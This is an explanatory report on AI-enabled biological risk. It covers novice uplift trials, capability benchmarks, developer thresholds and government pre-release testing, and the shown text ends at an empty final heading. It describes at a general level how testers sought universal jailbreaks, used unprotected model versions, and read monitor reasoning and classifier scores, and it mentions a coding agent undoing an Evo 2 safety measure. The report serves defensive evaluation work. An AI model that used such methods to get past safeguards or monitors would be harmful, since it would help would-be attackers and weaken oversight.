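# Government and industry cooperation on AI and biological threats: institutions and the sharing of test results

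## How AI could aid biological attacks, and how models are tested for it

Governments and AI companies work together to try to find out whether an AI model could help someone make a biological weapon, and to prevent it. Developers, the companies that train the models, control access to them. Governments hold much of the knowledge about biological weapons needed to judge how dangerous a model's answer is, and some of it is secret. Most of this work focuses on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time.

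Getting an answer from a chatbot is only one of many steps in a biological attack. In RAND's 2026 interview *Biosecurity in the Age of AI*, Steph Guerra, who leads the American research institute's work on AI and biotechnology, notes that an attacker would still have to get hold of materials, make and test the agent, turn it into a weapon and release it. She adds that the risk of the whole path is very hard to test. Researchers therefore test parts of it, and disagree about what the combined results show about the overall risk.

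### Language models and biological design tools

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn mostly from text. They can summarise papers, plan experiments, suggest why an experiment failed and write code. Biological design tools learn from protein or DNA sequences, and they predict how molecules will behave or propose new ones. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reviews both. Its examples of design tools include AlphaFold, which predicts the shape of a protein, and Evo, which generates DNA sequences as long as a genome. Researchers have used the Evo models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the resulting viruses were viable in the laboratory. As of that review, nobody had published an experimentally confirmed case of AI designing a new human pathogen.

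The usual worry about language models is that they could bring a person with little training closer to making a known pathogen, while the main worry about design tools is that a specialist could use them to make something new. Design tools have mostly needed a specialist to run them, but that is changing. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, found that general-purpose agents (language models that plan a task and operate software themselves) can start using specialised biological tools, which may lower the expertise a user needs. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes a person without biological expertise who used a coding agent to undo a safety measure in Evo 2. Many design tools are also freely available. Chan and colleagues cite a survey in which 61.5% of the tools that the surveyors classed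 as potentially dangerous were fully open source.

How much AI could help an attacker depends a good deal on who the attacker is. Chan and colleagues expect a lone actor to gain information and troubleshooting advice but still lack skill and equipment, while an organised group can pool skills and act on the same information. A specialist mostly gains speed and breadth. State programmes may gain the least relative to what they can already do, but because they have expert staff and good laboratories, even a modest gain could matter more in absolute terms. The right defence also depends on the attacker. According to the strategy RAND (2026) published in August, cutting off materials and information may be enough to stop a lone individual, whereas a well-funded group is more likely to respond to higher costs or a greater chance of being caught.

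### Uplift, safeguards and information hazards

Uplift is how much better a person does at a task with an AI model than with other resources, such as the internet. An impressive answer from a model does not by itself show uplift, because the person might have done just as well without it. For example, if 6% of people complete a task with a search engine and 6% complete it with a chatbot, the uplift is zero.

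In April 2026 several biosecurity experts told the New York Times that chatbots had given them detailed advice relevant to biological weapons. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the answers reflected public information and did not enable real-world harm, according to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026). Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a non-profit that builds biological tests for AI, takes a different view in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*. He sees a stark difference between asking one question and getting everything synthesised, and "trying and probably failing to search for the pieces yourself". Both can be right, because public information can still be out of a beginner's practical reach, and only testing can show how much a model helps a beginner overcome that.

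A safeguard is a measure that stops a model from giving dangerous help, such as training the model to refuse or adding a separate filter (a classifier) on its inputs and outputs. A capability evaluation measures what the model can do, regardless of what its safeguards block. Testers want to know both what a model can do and how well its safeguards work, because safeguards can fail. Guerra's team at RAND studied open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The team found that these models had capabilities comparable to those of frontier models and that removing their safeguards was cheap and easy. The capability evaluation is therefore the result that matters for an open-weight model.

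A model can also refuse so many requests that it becomes useless to a working biologist. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) uses 542 prompts to test for both too much refusal and too little. A model should refuse 398 of them when an ordinary user sends them, and answer the other 144. A good score on such a test is some evidence that the safeguards work, but very little evidence of what the model knows.

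*BioTIER* is also based on the idea of an information hazard, a risk that arises from spreading true information. Marshall and colleagues propose keeping a very small body of knowledge out of training data and away from general users, giving verified scientists access to a larger body of sensitive research knowledge, and having models answer everything else. Tests also create information hazards. Publishing the correct answer to a question hard enough to separate a capable model from a weak one gives readers some of the expertise being tested, so evaluators restrict access to some benchmarks.

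### Four kinds of test

Developers, outside organisations and government bodies (CAISI in the US Department of Commerce, and the UK's AI Security Institute, or UK AISI) test models for biological risk. They use question benchmarks, expert red-teaming, agent tasks and controlled trials with people.

A question benchmark is a fixed set of problems with known answers. The best known in this field is SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about what has gone wrong in a laboratory procedure. Leading virologists averaged 22% on the portions they took, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Chan and colleagues report that the best model in the original study scored 43.8%. The AI evaluation organisation METR (2026) notes that OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of the experts on questions in their own specialties. The newer models in the Hindustan Times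 article scored 55% to 61%.

Such tests cost little to run, and anyone with access can repeat them on each new model. However, *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many benchmark tasks no longer distinguish between strong models, and that recent gains are concentrated in the difficult tasks that researchers think are most relevant to real risk. Models still score well below 100% on some harder tests. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) tested whether nine models could work out the consequences of 149 changes that scientists had made to published laboratory procedures. Claude Opus 5 scored 59.2%, and the others scored between 34.1% and 47.1%. Experts write most of the questions in these tests, and they use technical language, so a high score shows what a model can offer someone who already knows how to ask the question and can spot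 a bad answer.

SecureBio's Bio Capabilities Index combines several benchmarks into one number, covering skills from laboratory troubleshooting to writing code for laboratory machines. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* shows the index rising clearly across successive generations of models. However, refusals count against a model's score, so a lower score may reflect stronger safeguards rather than less capability. Some newer models score below older ones in the same family because their developers added safeguards. The index is also based on tests done on computers, so a rising score does not by itself establish that a beginner has become more dangerous in a laboratory.

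In expert red-teaming, specialists play the attacker and see what they can get from a model. This can reveal dangers that the writers of a fixed question set didn't think of. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who tested a chatbot for its developer, said "It was answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it", as SFist relays from the New York Times. However, red-teaming has no comparison group. Relman could recognise which answers were good, which a beginner could not do, so his alarm is stronger evidence of what the model can produce than of what a novice could do with it. Results also depend on who does the probing and for how long.

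In an agent task, a model must do the work itself over many steps, using software tools. Chan and colleagues report in *ABC-Bench* (2026) that every agent tested beat the median human expert at designing DNA fragments, at a task concerning the screening of DNA orders, and at programming laboratory robots. They then tried the robot task in a real laboratory. A model wrote the control scripts, and the robot assembled the intended DNA in all three experiments. The researchers passed error messages back to the model until its script ran, which is ordinary programming practice but still human help. Such a result can show that software performs a step that used to need a trained person, but not whether an attacker would have the robot and materials or be able to complete the remaining steps.

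Only a controlled trial with people measures uplift directly. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to two groups, give one the models and the other only the internet, and compare how many in each group succeed. Marshall and colleagues call such studies expensive, slow and ethically constrained. A large trial can also take longer to run, analyse and publish than developers take to release the next model, so its results may be out of date when they appear.

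### What the trials with novices found

Early studies looked at written plans. Chan and colleagues summarise two of them. OpenAI tested 100 participants and found that GPT-4 gave at most a mild gain, which was not statistically significant. A RAND exercise found no significant difference between attack plans that teams drew up with and without a language model.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory trial of whether language models help novices do biological work. Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. It randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and the then-current models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The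 models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial came closer to measuring their capability than what the public could obtain from them. Participants attempted five tasks that together modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. Everyone received safety training and a four-hour introduction to using language models, but nobody taught them laboratory technique. They had to work out what to do and choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. Those judging the samples did not know which group had produced them.

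The main measure was completion of a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with models completed it (5.2%), against five of the 76 without (6.6%), a ratio of 0.79 with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are compatible with models cutting the success rate to about a quarter and with models more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, but the tasks proved far harder than expected. They calculate that with so few completions the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that the models had no effect.

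The partial results, however, suggest some benefit. People with models did better on the cell culture task (68.8% against 55.3%, just short of statistical significance) and finished it about six days sooner. More of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the team tracked. In an analysis added after the main one, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to language models multiplies success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The estimated probability that access helps at all is 85.5%. The best single guess is a modest benefit, and increases in success much above two and a half times look unlikely for those models, users and tasks.

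*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), published in the same month, reported a much more alarming result. Novices worked on eight sets of biology problems on computers, spending up to 13 hours on the longest. Those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts using the internet on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. Nearly nine in ten participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. The models often scored higher alone than with a novice in charge, so the novices did not use all the help available.

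The 4.16 multiplier calls for caution. Ten people without a scientific background did the written tasks, alternating between working with and without models, and another 47 did the programming tasks, typically one each. All of them knew which condition they were in. A large multiple of a small number can also still be small. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical blog post, puts accuracy at about 5% without models and 17% with them. These figures are rough at best, since their ratio is about 3.4 rather than 4.16, but the Hindustan Times article also reports low accuracy for assisted novices. They scored 28% on the virology test, about half of what the newest models score unaided.

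The two studies conflict less than their headlines do, because answering a hard question about an experiment is different from getting the experiment to work. Chan and colleagues warn against comparing the estimates directly. There is disagreement about why the laboratory group did so poorly. One explanation is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people acquire through hands-on practice and which is hard to convey in text. Consistent with this, both groups in the trial by Hong and colleagues named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. If tacit knowledge is the obstacle, a more capable chatbot will not help a beginner much.

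Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) offer another explanation in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* In an analysis by SecureBio and RAND of the participants' transcripts, published in November, they found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice. Hong and colleagues had also noticed this, especially in one task where the models often proposed the wrong materials. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told the Hindustan Times that the answers often "looked plausible but were wrong". Rodriguez and colleagues chart the accuracy of model advice rising from mid-2025 to 2026, with a 2026 model choosing correctly where an older one had failed, so the trial is a poor guide to current models. This does not show that novices would now succeed, since nobody has published a repeat of the trial with 2026 models, and novices could still make mistakes when following correct advice.

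The importance of hands-on skill is disputed. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) draw on their own and their SecureBio colleagues' years in laboratories to argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic skills, and that inexperience is a weak basis for security policy. However, the trial left out whole stages of a real project, such as acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, and participants never had to combine the tasks into one continuous project. A real attacker might therefore do worse than the participants did, or much better with more time and training.

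Even an agreed figure for uplift would not measure risk. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that if a future repeat of the trial found fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely, so they expected most of the extra skill never to turn into attacks. The difference between uplift and risk depends on how many people want to carry out an attack, which no test of a model measures. David Manheim, founder of the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, told Transformer that the first thing to ask about terrorism is why there is so little of it.

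### Where developers place their models

Developers have to decide on safeguards before anyone settles these arguments, so they set thresholds, which are levels of capability that call for stricter measures. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all tightened their precautions because, according to the Hindustan Times article, they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background develop biological weapons. Anthropic based its decision partly on its own trials with novices. Zhang and colleagues report that Claude notably improved the novices' performance on tasks about acquiring such weapons.

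Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers helping people with a basic technical background make known kinds of weapons, while CB-2 covers novel weapons and help for experts. Marshall and colleagues report that Anthropic found evidence that Claude Opus 4.8 could plausibly give CB-1 help and applied matching safeguards, but judged that the model does not cross CB-2. OpenAI classes GPT-5.5 as "High" in biology and chemistry, a level that, like CB-1, mainly concerns novices and known threats. Google DeepMind places Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro below its Critical Capability Level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Gemini 3 Pro did reach the company's lower alert threshold, and the company deployed precautionary measures for both models.

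None of these classifications covers newer models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were already in use by August 2026. A "High" or CB-1 label means that a company judged it could not safely assume its model would not provide such help. That judgement requires less evidence than a trial showing that novices succeed. Each developer also writes its own definitions and runs its own, largely proprietary, tests against them. If one company's model is labelled "High" and another's is labelled below a critical level, an official cannot tell from the labels whether the models differ or only the definitions and tests do.

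## Why governments and AI developers are asked to work together

The case for cooperation starts from a difference in what governments and AI developers know and can do. An official who wanted to check the basis for a "High" or CB-1 label would need access to the model, preferably with its safeguards off, and help from engineers who know how to get the best performance from it. The developer has both, but lacks good information about who might try to make a biological weapon and how much progress they have made.

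### What each side has

Only the developer of a closed model can run it without safeguards, and only the developer can retrain it if testers find something alarming. In 2023 Anthropic gave biosecurity experts an interface to its model without the monitoring used on the public version (*Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety*, 2023). The results worried the company, which then found that changing the model's training reduced harmful outputs and that filters made it harder to collect the many accurate pieces of information an attacker would need.

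Developers can also see how people use their models. *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) describes how OpenAI's automated systems look for suspicious biological activity, block answers that seem unsafe and pass some cases to human reviewers. In egregious cases, the company may notify the police. An intelligence agency would learn nothing about these users by testing the same model. However, the company's records cover only users of its own service, so they miss anyone running an open-weight model on a private computer.

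Anthropic argues in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) that government knowledge of threats and industry knowledge of AI complement each other. Governments know more about who might want to carry out an attack, because their intelligence agencies collect evidence about this.

Secrecy also makes some of this knowledge hard for a company to get elsewhere. Anthropic tests its models for nuclear risks with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons. In *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership*, the company explains that the sensitivity of the subject makes such testing "challenging for a private company acting alone". A company cannot design a test if it is not allowed to know the correct answers. The case for government help is weaker in biology,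 because much of the relevant science is published and many people outside government can judge it. For example, most of OpenAI's expert red-teamers cannot tell whether a biological answer is dangerous, and most biologists have little experience of breaking safeguards, so the company pairs them up. That is a good reason to involve biologists, but they could come from a university rather than from government.

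The case for involving governments in particular rests on the intelligence they hold, whatever they know from weapons programmes, and their powers. A developer can hold back its own model, but it cannot make a competitor do the same, stockpile vaccines for a whole country or require DNA manufacturers to check their customers. In *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026), OpenAI asks governments to choose priorities, provide secure places for evaluation, fund testing, speed up procurement and support manufacturing.

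If all this is right, neither governments nor developers can judge the danger well or deal with it alone, which is a reason for them to test together and exchange information. It leaves open who decides when they disagree and whether developers should be required to take part, and those who call for cooperation differ on both points.

### Who has asked for what

In July 2023 seven leading AI companies made voluntary commitments at the White House, including internal and external testing for risks in areas such as biosecurity. Four days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the US Senate to go further. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), he reported that current models could fill in some of the difficult steps towards a biological weapon, "but incompletely and unreliably". He extrapolated that in two to three years they might fill in all of them without added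 safeguards. He wanted a law requiring new models to pass safety tests before release, and suggested that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US measurement agency, oversee the tests. He also asked for research funding, because the science of testing AI was at an early stage.

Anthropic published a summary of the underlying work the next day. Biosecurity experts had spent more than 150 hours with its model over six months. The company called the details highly sensitive and shared them only with suitable audiences, so the public had to take the central finding largely on trust. Anthropic asked developers to share risks and remedies with each other and with "select government agencies", and wanted new, impartial organisations to carry out evaluations.

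In March 2025 the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) asked the new US administration to have the AI Safety Institute "or its equivalent" develop biosecurity tests, with public and private input, as a step towards standards. That June, OpenAI said it expected its coming models to reach its "High" level in biology. It argued that working more closely with experts and governments would reveal problems that no organisation could find alone, and it invited government researchers and non-profits to a biodefence summit. It also wanted better synthesis screening (checks on orders for synthetic DNA) and earlier detection of new pathogens. Unlike Amodei two years before, OpenAI did not ask for mandatory tests.

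The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) made cooperation federal policy in July. Part of its reasoning is that American companies lead in AI, so foreign adversaries are likely to soon have models with dangers similar to those in American ones. Testing an American model would therefore help officials understand those threats even if nobody ever misuses that model. Under the plan, CAISI leads the evaluation of frontier models for national security risks, including biological weapons, "in partnership with frontier AI developers" and with other agencies that have relevant expertise. CAISI, national security agencies and research institutions are to build the tests together and keep them up to date.

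The plan's biosecurity passage would also require institutions with federal research funding to use synthetic DNA suppliers that screen both sequences and customers. It calls for enforcement because voluntary promises are not enough. A White House office would bring government and industry together to work out how suppliers can share data about possibly malicious customers. These requirements apply to research institutions, and the passages do not oblige AI developers to submit models for testing.

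In *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, Melissa Hopkins of the Johns Hopkins centre welcomes these provisions but urges CAISI to be selective. She recommends starting with the worst outcomes, above all pandemics, then identifying the capabilities that could lead to them and writing tests for those capabilities. Developers already run long and costly sets of biological tests, and she thinks copying them would strain the government's limited resources and draw attention to lesser dangers. She also wants CAISI to offer tests to the makers of a very small number of biological design tools, such as Evo 2. These tools are smaller than frontier models but may be more dangerous because of the data they are trained on.

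By 2026, interest in AI and biological threats extended well beyond the AI companies. That March, the Center for Global Security Research at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, held a workshop on biosecurity. The workshop summary, CGSR (2026), describes the intersection of AI and biology as a "boutique issue" two years earlier and "center stage" by the time of the workshop.

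The most demanding proposals came in August 2026 in *Deterrence by Resilience*, a report from Harvard's Belfer Center. It recommends requiring developers by law to test advanced models for biological risk before release, monitor them for misuse afterwards and report incidents. A federal body such as CAISI would set the standards. Developers that arrange independent audits and strong safeguards would receive benefits such as tax credits, preference in government purchasing or some protection from liability. The report also recommends a reserve of private laboratories, computing power and manufacturing capacity that the government could use in a biological emergency.

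### Why biology may be harder than cybersecurity

SecureBio cites the case of Anthropic's Claude Mythos in its argument for acting early. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* recounts that Anthropic restricted public access in April 2026 because the model could find and exploit unknown weaknesses in software. Selected companies and government agencies got early access, which gave them time to find and protect vulnerable systems. SecureBio calls this an ad hoc success, because it depended on one company's decision to behave responsibly.

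The public release of another Anthropic model, Fable, two months later went less smoothly. Officials feared that users could get around its safeguards and raised their concerns in informal talks. The Commerce Department reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals from the model, and the company withdrew it worldwide. The department later lifted the restrictions but kept the right to reimpose them.

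SecureBio expects a similar moment in biology and thinks improvising then would be more dangerous. In cybersecurity, a model can find a weakness, write code to exploit it and run that code, all on a computer, so testers can watch most of the attack. Biological harm requires materials, equipment and laboratory work, so SecureBio expects dangerous capability to emerge gradually, with no single clear line, and officials may be unsure what should count as dangerous. The possible damage also differs because a pathogen can copy itself and spread.

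The physical steps also help defenders, because they give a government several more chances to stop an attacker than it would have against a software attack. This weakens the claim that biology is the more dangerous case overall, but the comparison still supports preparing early. Software companies could use their early access to Mythos to repair their products. A few weeks' warning would achieve much less against a biological threat, because making a vaccine requires laboratories, trials and factories.

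SecureBio makes three requests. First, independent evaluators should get meaningful access to models, and the government should require independent biological tests of any model it buys or deploys. Second, technical bodies should standardise the tests so that scores are comparable across models. Third, unverified users should not get advanced biological capabilities by default. SecureBio acknowledges that these measures would not settle who has the power to declare that a model has crossed a threshold, or what should happen next. The Commerce Department improvised that decision in the case of Fable.

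### Safety and benefit as one project

Most of these calls for cooperation treat protection against misuse and progress in medicine as one project. The simplest reason is that the same skill can serve both medicine and misuse. A model that can explain why an experiment failed is useful to a vaccine researcher, and perhaps also to someone trying to grow a pathogen. If a developer blocks such answers for everyone, the researcher loses that help too.

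OpenAI's solution is to give vetted institutions more detail than it gives the general public. In 2026 it introduced GPT-Rosalind, a model for biological research, and set up a way for trusted government partners to use its most advanced life-science capabilities. It argues that the evaluations, access controls and monitoring that reduce misuse also allow it to release such tools to scientists. The Belfer Center similarly argues that the national infrastructure that keeps the United States ahead in biotechnology also helps it defend against biological threats. Hopkins adds that good testing could increase public confidence in AI companies and help them compete abroad.

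There are still drawbacks. Unvetted students and small laboratories get a less helpful model. The Belfer Center accepts that regulation often brings compliance costs, and wants the government to keep checking how regulation affects innovation. In 2023, Amodei told the Senate that rigorous standards might cause "a substantial slowdown in AI development" and that this might be necessary.

Developers can also make money from the beneficial side of this work. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that safety and security services would "pencil out for investors" and that it would help start-ups in the field grow faster. In its biodefence plan, it advises governments to modernise their purchasing and connect AI to existing public health programmes. The advice may be good, but OpenAI sells AI and could profit if governments follow it.

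### Could industry capture the process?

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, and cooperation on AI can lead to it in several ways. Officials who depend on a company's engineers to explain a model may adopt the company's view of which tests matter. They also have a reason not to upset the company if it can withdraw access at any time. Rich developers can afford expensive tests more easily than new competitors can. The Action Plan, in a passage reproduced in CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025), quotes Vice President Vance's warning that onerous regulation would "unfairly benefit incumbents". A company's warning that its model might help make a weapon can also advertise how powerful the model is.

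Some of the conditions for capture already exist. SecureBio reports that evaluators' access varies by developer, that companies often decide what the evaluators may test, and that nothing requires the companies to act on the results. Closer ties can also create security problems. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* warns that when AI companies and national laboratories work together, sensitive data moves through more organisations, some with weaker security, and attackers have more targets.

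The developers' record does not fit the publicity theory very well. OpenAI published the unimpressive result for GPT-4 in *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), and Anthropic disclosed that an eight-person laboratory trial found no evidence of uplift from Claude. Neither result makes a model sound powerful. Amodei also asked for tests that his own company's models could fail. That is some evidence of sincerity, although a leading developer might expect to pass tests that would hold back its rivals.

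It also matters that organisations with no frontier model to sell have called for much the same thing, though they have some ties to the industry. Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026), who wrote the Belfer report, acknowledge consulting people at AI and biotechnology companies. SecureBio builds biological tests and would probably get more work if the government required them.

A better reply to the capture objection is that if the government stays out, developers write the tests, grade them and decide what to do about the results, which gives industry more control than a badly designed partnership would. The objection is therefore strongest against particular terms, such as letting a company choose what others may test. Another Belfer Center paper proposes that the government define the safety outcomes and license private auditors to enforce them. This could help, but if developers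 can choose their auditors, they will favor lenient ones, so the government still needs people who know enough to recognize a lenient audit.

### Can governments do their part?

Governments may not have enough specialists who understand both AI and biology. Hopkins advises agencies to recruit them and warns against relying on generalists. The Action Plan makes hiring AI researchers a priority, which suggests that the White House also sees a shortage. Cooperation can help because officials learn about models by working with them, but they will learn mostly from the companies they are supposed to judge.

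Politics is a more serious difficulty. Under the Action Plan, NIST is to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on AI risk. CAISI, which is part of NIST, is to test whether American models can help with weapons and to check Chinese models for Communist Party talking points. The plan would also limit federal contracts for language models to developers whose systems are free of "top-down ideological bias". Caleb Withers of CNAS, an American security think tank, says such bias "can be in the eye of the beholder". A developer might reasonably worry that information it shares for one purpose will affect how the government treats the company in other matters.

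A dispute in early 2026 showed how this could happen. Anthropic refused to let the US military use Claude for fully autonomous lethal weapons or mass domestic surveillance. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the defence secretary designated it a "supply chain risk". The Energy Department began reviewing all its work with Anthropic, including a joint project to detect when people seek nuclear knowledge for harmful purposes (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). The dispute over military contracts put this safety work in doubt, although nobody had complained about it.

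SecureBio's response to erratic government is to settle procedures and obtain independent test results before a crisis. The Fable episode supports this approach, because the Commerce Department intervened without a proper process. Keeping governments at a distance does not stop them from acting, and they are likely to act with less information. Reliable tests would not stop a president from making a political decision, though they would make it easier to criticise. Separating the officials who test models from those who buy them would also help, so that a failed contract need not end a safety project.

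### Is the danger large enough to justify it?

Sceptics can cite the null results that also count against the publicity theory, and the laboratory trial with mid-2025 models. War on the Rocks (2026) adds that current biological design tools cannot create a pathogen from scratch that could cause a pandemic. The developers are cautious too. OpenAI says its assessments rest on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a weapon, and Anthropic describes the danger as unlikely but severe. The two to three years in Amodei's forecast have now passed, and nobody has publicly shown that a model can give a novice all the missing steps.

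However, the early reassuring studies measured less than some of their conclusions suggested. Walsh (2024) points out that RAND tested only planning, and OpenAI only the search for key pieces of information. Anthropic's eight-person trial did test laboratory work, but the tasks were basic and both groups did surprisingly well, which left little room for Claude to help. Anthropic took this as a hint that a lack of hands-on skill may be less of a barrier than many believe. The trial was too small to settle the matter, and novices in the much larger trial that followed did far worse.

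The argument from complementary knowledge requires only that the danger could be large, that nobody yet knows whether it is, and that governments and developers each hold part of the answer. This justifies joint testing, which costs little compared with a pandemic and could also show that a fear is exaggerated. The argument gives weaker support to the Belfer Center's binding rules, or to keeping useful models from scientists, because those measures have drawbacks whether or not the threat is real.

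## How government institutes test models before release

CAISI in the United States and UK AISI in Britain test models before developers release them. By October 2026 the Trump administration had renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but almost everything known about its testing dates from before the change.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) is one of the fullest public accounts of government testing for biological risks. UK AISI began trying to bypass the company's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025. It continued through the July release of ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer, and the August release of GPT-5. The account covers most of the steps from getting access to a model to repairing its safeguards. The agreements that precede testing are easier to trace in the United States.

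### The agreement

Testing starts with a voluntary agreement. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed memoranda of understanding with the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI. According to Campus Technology's *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024), the institute would get access to both companies' new models before and after release, assess what the models could do, and work on ways to reduce the risks.

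On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says that CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the AI Action Plan. According to MeriTalk, those partnerships were the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The agreements provide for joint research and for testing before and after release, and allow some of this work to be done in classified settings.

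NIST did not say which terms had changed, how long before release a developer must hand over a model, whether the developer must respond to the findings, or whether CAISI may publish them if the developer objects. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much testing the five companies have agreed to.

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. That is about two a month if the count starts with the 2024 agreements. NIST did not break this number down by subject, so the total is a poor guide to how much biological testing CAISI has done.

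NIST describes CAISI's staff as experts in machine learning and cybersecurity, so much of the knowledge about biological weapons probably comes from other agencies. One route is the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a group of experts from across government that CAISI convenes. The Commerce Department set it up in November 2024 with members from the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the National Institutes of Health. Evaluators from other agencies may take part in CAISI's tests, and they regularly give feedback through the taskforce. In principle, this lets a civilian testing body use what weapons specialists know, but NIST gave no example of a biological test that the taskforce had improved, so it is hard to tell how well the arrangement works.

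### Access, with and without safeguards

To measure a model's capabilities apart from its safeguards, testers ask for a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse or has stripped of some of the usual protections. NIST says that developers "frequently" give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards. In some evaluations, then, CAISI may see only the protected model, and a low score could reflect either its safeguards or a lack of capability.

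OpenAI gave UK AISI access to helpful-only models, unreleased prototypes of safeguards, and its internal guidance on what counts as biological misuse. The testers could also read the written reasoning of the models that OpenAI uses to monitor conversations, which helped them find out more quickly why a monitor had missed something. OpenAI switched off particular protections so that the testers could examine the others separately. It also turned off the system that bans suspicious accounts, which would otherwise have kept interrupting the work.

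Anthropic took a similar approach with both institutes. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the company gave them versions of its models that ranged from completely unprotected to fully protected. Testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then refine it against stronger and stronger defences. The unprotected version also served as a baseline. If a tester gets past a safeguard and receives a vague or wrong answer, the safeguard has failed but an attacker has gained little, and the unprotected model shows how good the answer could have been.

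Anthropic also gave the testers documents on the design of its safeguards and on weaknesses it already knew about, so they had some idea where to look. The testers could see the scores its classifiers gave each exchange, which showed them whether an attack was getting closer to success.

Both companies say they gave testers access to their systems, which suggests that the testers connected to models the companies were running rather than holding copies, although neither company says so outright. The distinction matters for security because a stolen copy of a frontier model without safeguards would be far more dangerous than a leaked report about it.

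### The tests

The institutes test both capabilities and safeguards, but their capability evaluations are less well documented. OpenAI wrote in September 2025 that CAISI had been evaluating its models for more than a year in several areas, including chemistry and biology, but it did not describe those tests or give results.

Governments have a good reason to keep their test questions private. If the questions circulate widely, developers may train models on them, deliberately or not, and a high score then shows only that the answers were in a model's training data. Max Fenkell of Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, made this argument in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. He was presenting DualChem, a set of 600 questions about chemistry that people could use for good or ill. Scale developed the set with CAISI and released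 it in October 2026.

Scale ran about 30 frontier models on DualChem. They answered roughly half the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%. The models still answered most of the questions they identified as having a possible harmful use, and they did not refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low. Scale's research lead, Madhu Sehwag, found this the most surprising result. She also said the researchers wanted to study uplift for novices, which a question set alone cannot measure. DualChem covers chemistry, and CAISI has published no biological equivalent from the partnership.

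Safeguard testing is better documented. UK AISI's team included biosecurity specialists and specialists in attacking AI systems. They looked for universal jailbreaks, which are methods that defeat a model's safeguards on a wide range of dangerous requests. They tested individual answers and the complete product, including the filters and monitors around the model. They worked by hand and with automated tools.

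UK AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and UK AISI attacked it again. The two teams met about once a week, and OpenAI built special configurations so the testers could follow up on their findings. Anthropic kept daily contact with the institutes during critical phases. Both companies concluded that testers find more through a long collaboration than in a single test just before release. Testers need time to learn how a system works, and a single test gives them no chance to check whether a repair worked.

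### What the testers found, and what changed

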